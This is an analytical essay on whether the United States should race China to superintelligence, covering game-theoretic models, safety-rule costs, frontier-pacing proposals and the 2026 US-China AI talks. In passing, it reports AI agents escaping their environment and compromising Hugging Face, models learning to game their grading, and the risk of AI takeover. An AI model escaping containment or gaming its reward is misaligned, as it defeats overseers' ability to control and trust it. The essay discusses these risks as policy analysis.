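Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task) are also reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and ask what would follow.

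Racing creates a danger of war. If China's leaders expected an American project to make their nuclear weapons useless, they would have a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before it was finished. They might not attack if they did not understand the threat, but then the United States would have no rival to race. They might not attack if the project was secret, but data centres large enough for it are hard to hide. They might not attack if they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety.

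Losing control of AI would also be worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat the strongest armies could also defeat the country that built it. For one country to gain such an advantage before others caught up, AI would probably have to improve very fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it.

The last danger is to democracy, because the company, official or project leader in control of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over China. A coup would be much easier, and a secret, hurried project would give Congress and the public little chance to prevent one.

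The argument does not apply to every leadership measure. Katzke and Futerman say the United States can keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually can reject their conclusion, but in that case a country that comes second can catch up, so there is less reason to hurry.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) also lists war and loss of control, but its third danger is simply that the United States might provoke a race and lose it. It treats a Chinese first attack as less certain, because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely risky. It gives more weight to governments letting AI make launch decisions to save time in a crisis, and to each side misjudging the other's strength, because nobody can count AI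 capabilities the way they count missiles.

It also describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. If five laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether countries can avoid a race depends on what each one gains by racing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In a stag hunt, each hunter would rather help catch a stag if the others do too, but one who doubts the others will hunt a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does.

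In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their explanation.) If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. An agreement could therefore survive with imperfect inspections.

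That low threshold depends on racing alone being worth 2. If it were worth 9, a country would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same. If it were worth 12, the country would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt. People who disagree about which game describes the race often disagree about this payoff.

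*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, measuring a country's security by its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down to work on safety becomes less secure immediately, while the danger it avoids lies in the future. Each country therefore cuts safety to the minimum.

The US and China could still race even if both feared extinction from AI. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will race. It would change its mind if it could be confident that China would stop too.

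Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also call the contest a stag hunt, but because one country's use of an AI model does not use it up. This argument is weaker, since two countries can run the same model and still care a great deal about who has the better one, especially in cyberwarfare.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models handle such dilemmas, classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. Slowing down can give a rival an advantage, but sharing a method for keeping AI under control gives away very little, since no country gains when its rival loses control. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised nuclear launches. Countries could share safety research in the same way, and it would be worth funding in either game.

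The size of the lead also affects whether countries race. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two countries that are nearly level and see a large prize for winning will both race, unless they think that losing control of AI would be very harmful. When one is far ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. A leader that pauses therefore cannot assume that its rival will do the same.

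### The payoff table with a chance of disaster

In the original example, which used invented payoffs, investing in leadership was worth 8 if China advanced and 2 if it stagnated. If racing also adds a 0.5% chance of a disaster with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 5 in both futures.

| | China advances | China stagnates |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest, without the added risk** | 8 | 2 |
| **Invest, with the added risk** | 3 | −3 |
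| **Best other use of the money** | 3 | 3 |
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 0 |

A half-point rise in the risk of disaster lowers the value of investing to 3 − 6p, where p is the probability that China stagnates. Before the rise, investing was worthwhile whether or not China stagnated. Now it beats doing nothing only if p is below 0.5, and it never beats the best other use of the money, which is as good if China advances and much better if China stagnates.

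The result depends heavily on the size of the risk. Roussel and colleagues assume, based on surveys of AI researchers, that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and a full pause carries none. That would subtract 150 in this table. Someone who thinks racing adds only 0.01% would subtract 0.1 and could ignore the risk. This range is far wider than any plausible disagreement about Chinese growth.

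The added risk from racing would not necessarily disappear if China's AI progress stalled, because American companies also race one another. It could be smaller, though, since the companies could no longer use China as an argument against safety rules.

Only some leadership measures increase the risks from AI itself. Medical research, power lines and most visas do little to speed up the development of the most capable models. A crash programme to build superintelligence does speed it up, as does abolishing safety tests. More government capacity to test models should reduce the risk.

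The relevant risk is the amount that American haste adds, which could be negative. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1% if a careful American laboratory builds a powerful system first, 2% if a hurried American one does, and 4% if a hurried Chinese one does. If American laboratories win 90% of the time by hurrying and 70% of the time by being careful, the total risk is 2.2% with haste and 1.9% with care, so haste adds 0.3 percentage points. But if careful American laboratories would win only half the time, the risk with care is 2.5%, and haste is safer. In this example, care is safer as long as careful American laboratories would win more than 60% of the time.

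### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race for the sake of safety. He wrote that a healthy lead could be "cashed in" later for extra months to work on controlling AI. The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports one part of his argument, because in it a leader who is further ahead can take more care.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that this plan assumes too much. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead, and the United States would have to be willing to use its lead to improve safety. The paper finds little evidence of that willingness in the Trump administration, which has cited the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason against regulation.

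Leading AI companies have sometimes slowed down, at least briefly. Anthropic held back Mythos, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But OpenAI paused after something had gone wrong, while Aschenbrenner's plan requires a country to stop before that, perhaps for much longer, when its lead is most valuable.

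### How much speed safety rules cost

Another reply is that ordinary safety rules hardly slow anyone down. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the main American safety bills would require large developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results to the government.

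He based his cost estimate on two nonprofits that already run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, whose budgets he put at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. GPT-6 had not yet been trained when he wrote, but training it would probably cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1%. He added another 1% for the rules that safety advocates were likely to ask for next, such as outside audits.

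Alexander assumed that the United States had ten times as much compute as China. A 2% rise in training costs would shrink an American model from 10 times the size of China's best to about 9.8 times. He also equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If equal percentage increases in compute take equal time, a 2% loss would shorten that lead by roughly three to six days.

He considered that he might have underestimated the cost of each rule by a factor of ten, and that there might be ten such rules. Ten rules that each raised costs by 10% would cut the American advantage from ten to one to about 3.9 to one, which could matter in a close race. He thinks chip sales matter far more, because exporting advanced chips freely could cut the advantage to about two to one. Some safety rules might lengthen the American lead, since protecting a model from theft also keeps out Chinese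 spies.

The estimate is rough, and the cost of delay is its least certain part, but it is hard to see how rules like these could make the United States lose its lead. The estimate does not cover a deliberate slowdown of several months, which would cost far more than 2%. Alexander notes that most advocates of a pause want China to pause too.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticizes the opposite policy of giving up safety rules to win the race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." He rejects the three claims it depends on: that a faster country can keep its lead, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that being ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He argues that if every country drops its rules to get ahead, none gains a lasting advantage,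 and all face more cyberattacks, easier access to biological weapons and AI that nobody can control.

Abiri and Alexander agree most clearly about safety rules. If the rules cause a delay of only a few days, abolishing them gains only a few days. Abiri's broader view that good rules can speed up innovation has less support, because much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation. His point about lost leads is only partly right, because the United States keeps gaining new advantages as it loses old ones.

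American rules can also do less on their own when Chinese laboratories catch up quickly. If a Chinese laboratory releases a similar model without safeguards a few months later, the rules have delayed the danger only by those months. That delay can be enough to fix software flaws, but it does not solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence.

### Pacing the frontier

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the added risk is not negligible. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models acting against the company's intentions had been low in July. But METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited capability, and less to safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher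 risk. Limited capability offers less protection as models improve, and they are now improving faster than before.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, went further in November. Forbes Australia reported that he told an audience in Toronto he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Other experts put the risk much lower. Training rewards models for high scores, and Christiano worries that they are learning to game the grading instead of helping people. This problem would exist without China, but a race leaves less time to solve it.

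In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved control and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

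More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*. The headline overstates their request, since they did not ask the government to impose a slowdown now. OpenAI has separately called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Critics reply that government intervention could mainly protect the largest companies from competition.

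The proposals have since become more specific. The Next Web reported that on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

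Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on that measure and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success at tasks. If he is right, companies could stay within the limit while their models kept getting stronger. Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests this matters because restraint is harder to sustain when rivals cannot see how capable each other's models are.

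An agreement among American companies would also leave Chinese companies free to continue. Public Chinese models are about three months behind, so if the United States stopped completely, China could catch up in about that time, or somewhat longer if distilling American models is an important source of Chinese progress. A longer pause would have to include China, or the United States would have to accept losing its lead in models.

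## Whether competition with China should organise American policy

A long pause in AI development would need China's agreement, yet the White House opens its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Because China is the only close rival, this makes competition with China an organising frame, the idea a government uses to rank its goals and justify its policies.

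### Good investments and good reasons

People often conflate the claim that the investments are worth making with the claim that rivalry with China should be the reason for making them and the way to choose between them. Most of the evidence for the first claim concerns research, skilled immigrants and electricity, and much of it has nothing to do with China. Someone can accept all of it and still think that beating China is a poor guide to which investments to make.

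The difference matters when money is short. Suppose three measures cost the same, and give them invented values:

| Measure | Worth without a rival | Extra worth against China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Medical research** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **Visas for AI researchers** | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **Subsidy for data centres** | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A government that ranks measures by their effect on China would fund the data centres first and the medical research last. Ranking them by their total value reverses that order. Total value still includes the effect on China, so one can reject competition with China as the organising principle without thinking that China is harmless.

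If the data centres were worth 30 against China instead of 3, both rankings would put them first. People who expect the winner of the AI race to gain a decisive strategic advantage are in effect assuming a value like that. Calling the focus on China narrow-minded does not answer them, because the disagreement is about how large the value is.

### What China is trying to do

One objection to organising policy around competition is that it misdescribes China's aims. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer, which quotes him, collects evidence that China's government has other priorities. Its AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of national AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The initiative focuses on using AI across industries, mainly to raise growth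 and cope with an ageing population. In the five-year plan it published in March 2026, China does mention general AI, but promises only to "explore development paths" for it. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a state-led attempt to build AGI would probably require.

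Chinese companies also compete in other AI races, which Kyle Chan lists as efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes this to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policy.

There is evidence on the other side too. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, said that Xi Jinping sees AI as a rare chance to change the technological balance of power (Forlini 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

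Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The gap could reflect modest aims or a shortage of money and chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with so few advanced chips. If she is right, China's restraint is partly due to the chip shortage, and China could become more ambitious if chips became plentiful.

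A defender of the frame can reply that China could be a rival without chasing superintelligence. A country that spreads AI through its factories and army faster than the United States would gain a great deal of power, as Jeffrey Ding's work on earlier technologies suggests. The evidence is therefore strong against the idea that two governments are racing to build AGI, but it hardly weakens the view that China is a serious competitor. If the contest is mainly about adoption, though, a crash programme to build the best model is the wrong way to compete.

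### Whether talk of a race creates one

Ó hÉigeartaigh also fears that the race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The security dilemma applies here to what Washington says as well as what it does, because Beijing cannot observe American intentions and has to infer them from both.

In an invented example, Beijing initially sees a 30% chance that Washington wants to dominate China and not just to grow richer. It then sees a boom in data centres. A government seeking dominance would encourage that boom 90% of the time and one seeking only growth 60% of the time, so Beijing's estimate rises to 39%. Next, American officials announce a race for global dominance. If a government seeking dominance would do so 80% of the time and one seeking only growth 20% of the time, the estimate rises to 72%.

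But American politicians also talk this way to win votes, whatever their aims. If a government seeking growth would announce a race 60% of the time, the suspicion rises only to 46%. Beijing can learn less from race talk as it becomes more routine in Washington.

Suspicion can spoil even a proposal for restraint. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published a letter calling for pacing frontier AI development and asking the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit". Forlini reports that many in China took such calls as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong called the letter "self-serving editorializing". The suspicion had some basis, since Amodei had also repeated that the United States should not sell China advanced chips. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes each government as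 seeing the other as the problem.

American alarm about losing to China began in 2017, after China's State Council published its goal for 2030. The broad chip controls came five years later, so it is too simple to say that Washington started the race. Chen thinks Xi will pursue his own agenda whatever Washington does. Framing AI as a competition may make China more suspicious and its effort larger, but it probably did not create that effort.

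### What the frame favours at home

"Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks told Transformer, describing an open secret in Washington. The investigation shows how AI companies have made use of this:

- In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting uses such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.
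- In 2024 a website that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In its advice on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

For example, the copyright dispute over whether AI companies should pay American authors is between two groups of Americans. Once one group can say that the other is helping China, the merits of the dispute matter less.

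Companies have also exaggerated the threat. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded this was a sales pitch.

Defence companies benefited from the same argument. Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, and Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. The Pentagon raised its budget request for AI from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts in those years. Some of that money may have been well spent, but Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear productivity gain from defence research.

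The race frame is also a poor guide for choosing between policies meant to beat China. President Biden's officials used the race to justify cutting off China's supply of advanced chips. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, used it to justify selling China more of them, because he preferred that China run its AI on American chips rather than make its own. Anthropic and Nvidia also disagree about chip sales, and each says its position is the way to win. Choosing between these positions requires evidence about Chinese chip production.

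One reply is that lobbyists exploit every popular cause, and if policy were organised around jobs, the same companies would promise jobs. A company's interest in an argument doesn't make the argument false, and the focus on China has also led to policies that hurt powerful companies. Nvidia, for example, lost much of its Chinese business because of export controls. It is also hard to show that the China argument changed any particular decision. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his main objection was that it applied only to the largest models.

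Transformer's article draws on a research paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, all critics of the race story, so it argues the case against that story as well as reporting it. The article is more credible because it also criticises supporters of the chip controls, even though Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded think tanks that helped to shape those controls. There is strong evidence that companies use the race story to win favours, but much weaker evidence on how often they succeed.

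### Who sets the agenda

Ali Wyne, an analyst of American foreign policy, argues in *America's Great-Power Opportunity* (2022) that a policy built around competitors leaves the United States reacting to their choices. He wants Washington to start from its own goals. The political scientist Daniel Nexon argued in "Against Great Power Competition", a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that competition is a means, and that a government that treats it as an end loses sight of what it is competing for.

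In the 1980s, the United States let Japan choose the field of competition and outspent it in response to a project that failed. A rival could even try to provoke such spending by announcing a cheap programme.

Van Jackson and Michael Brenes go further in *The Rivalry Peril* (2025), arguing that rivalry with China threatens peace and weakens American democracy. Campbell and Doshi, by contrast, hoped that a strong rival would help the United States renew itself. The China Initiative, a campaign against espionage, fits the more pessimistic view because it led many honest scientists of Chinese origin to consider leaving the country.

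Some goals, however, depend on what a rival does. A bank has to know what tools hackers have to keep them out, and an army has to plan for a particular opponent. Reacting to China is sensible in these cases. The objection to organising policy around competition is much stronger for medicine, basic science or the electricity grid, where Americans gain the same amount whatever China works on.

### Room for cooperation

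Framing AI policy as competition with China may also make it harder to cooperate on dangers that threaten both countries. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, held just as the White House published its Action Plan, a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The framing can therefore weaken the people in Beijing whom Washington would most like to win that argument.

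Competition with China is also used in the United States to argue against AI regulation and international cooperation. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI regulation, and conservatives attacked him for it. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, accused lawmakers who wanted more regulation of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

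But Bessent later led the American side in AI talks with China, which suggests that a government can compete and cooperate at once. Biden and Xi also cooperated in 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rivalry can even be a reason to talk. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

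### The case for keeping the frame

The main defence is political, because few voters demand general benefits that are spread thinly over many people and years, while a foreign rival frightens many people at once. Sacks meant her remark about the word "China" as a criticism, but it also supports this defence. If mentioning China gets things done, advocates of research funding have good reason to mention it. After Sputnik, American scientists who had wanted more money for years had no reason to refuse it.

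In recent years, when talk of a race was at its height, the administration proposed cutting federal research spending, made visas for skilled workers far more expensive, and left most of the CHIPS Act's research money on hold. Research funding and skilled immigration are among the measures with the best evidence of benefit whether or not China stagnates. Data centres and military AI have received much stronger support. Rivalry with China does attract money, but most of it seems to go to things that look like weapons or have rich companies behind them.

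The other defence, made by Noah Smith, is that an American lead makes agreement with Beijing more likely. This can be true, but only up to a point. Suppose the winner of the race gains 10 and the loser nothing, the added danger of racing lowers each country's payoff by 2, and an agreement would be worth 6 to the United States and 4 to China. China prefers the agreement if its chance of winning is below 60%, while the United States prefers it only if China's chance is above 20%.

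An agreement becomes possible if American policy cuts China's chance from 70% to 50%, but not if it cuts the chance to 10%, because the United States would then rather race. An agreement to freeze both countries where they stand would lock in the American lead, so China might value it at much less than 4 and demand something in return, such as chips.

### The AI talks of 2026

Trump and Xi's meetings in 2026 are a fair test of these claims because both governments were competing hard at the time. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two leaders agreed to begin new talks on AI safety, although CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the meeting mentioned the wider contest over technology.

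The calls for a slowdown came just before the second summit, in Washington. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's letter, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The same day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that Xi wanted serious talks on the safety of frontier models, but that the two sides had no common view of which models to test or how.

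When Xi and Trump met on 24 September, they addressed the warnings about AI together for the first time. Xi said that AI must always stay under human control. Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

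The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The White House said both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls them the "AI Dialogue".

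The White House also set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

In November the two countries cooperated and competed in the same week. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including those on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He insisted that the human-control agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,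 Bessent says* (2026).

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control and that Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, but it does not mention an agreement about military decisions.

| What the governments announced | What they have left open |
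|---|---|
| **A dialogue on risks and benefits** | Whether it can lead to any limits on AI |
| **A channel for warnings about incidents** | What counts as an incident, who runs the channel, and what happens after a warning |
| **Exchanges on how to test models before release** (Bessent's expectation) | Which models and which tests |
| **Human involvement in military decisions** (Bessent's account) | How either side would carry it out or check the other |

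Some of these gaps have lasted. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel. At the end of the month, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the military agreement would work.

Framing policy around competition clearly did not stop the two countries from talking, so the objection about cooperation is too strong if it means that rivals cannot cooperate at all. But nothing they agreed on requires either side to give up any of its position in AI. Warning a rival about an accident gives away little and could prevent a war if the rival would otherwise mistake the accident for an attack. A slowdown could erase the leader's lead, and Trump gave preserving that lead as his reason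 for resisting guardrails.

That does not prove that the race frame prevented a slowdown. Beijing also rejected a slowdown, and might have done so even if nobody in Washington had spoken of a race. The talks are also less than a year old. If the incident channel gains staff, rules and a record of use, defenders of the frame will have a much better example. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

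### If China stagnates and the reason lapses

According to the win-win argument, leadership measures are worth having even if China stagnates. But a measure that Congress passed only to beat China may not last long enough to be worth having in that case.

Suppose a research programme has a 40% chance of getting through Congress if it is presented on its general benefits, and would then last 20 years whatever happens in China. If it is presented as a way to beat China, it has a 70% chance of passing, but would last only 5 years instead of 20 if China stagnated. The first approach yields an average of 8 years of research. The second yields 14 years if China is certain to advance and 3.5 if China is certain to stagnate, so it is better only if the chance of stagnation is below about 57%. These numbers are invented, but in general the case for presenting research as part of a race depends on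 a forecast about China, which the win-win argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

Some policies adopted to compete with a rival can outlast it. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 included student loans, later called Perkins loans, that continued until 2017, about a quarter of a century after the Soviet Union collapsed. By then they had millions of borrowers, and colleges wanted to keep them. Advocates of research or a better grid could likewise use the rivalry with China to pass a law, while writing its general purposes and several years of funding into the text.

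The same staying power is a problem when a measure is no longer useful. Officials and companies that depend on the race have a reason to doubt any sign that China is weakening, much as warnings of a missile gap continued despite poor evidence. A chip company that export controls protect from competition would have a reason to defend them long after Chinese AI had stalled.

Export controls have no purpose without a rival, so they need a way to end more than any other measure does. Congress could set an expiry date and base any renewal on the measured gap between American and Chinese models and on China's chip output. It would have to allow for the chance that the controls themselves were causing a Chinese slowdown. Research grants and visas for engineers do not need this test because they are useful even without a rival.
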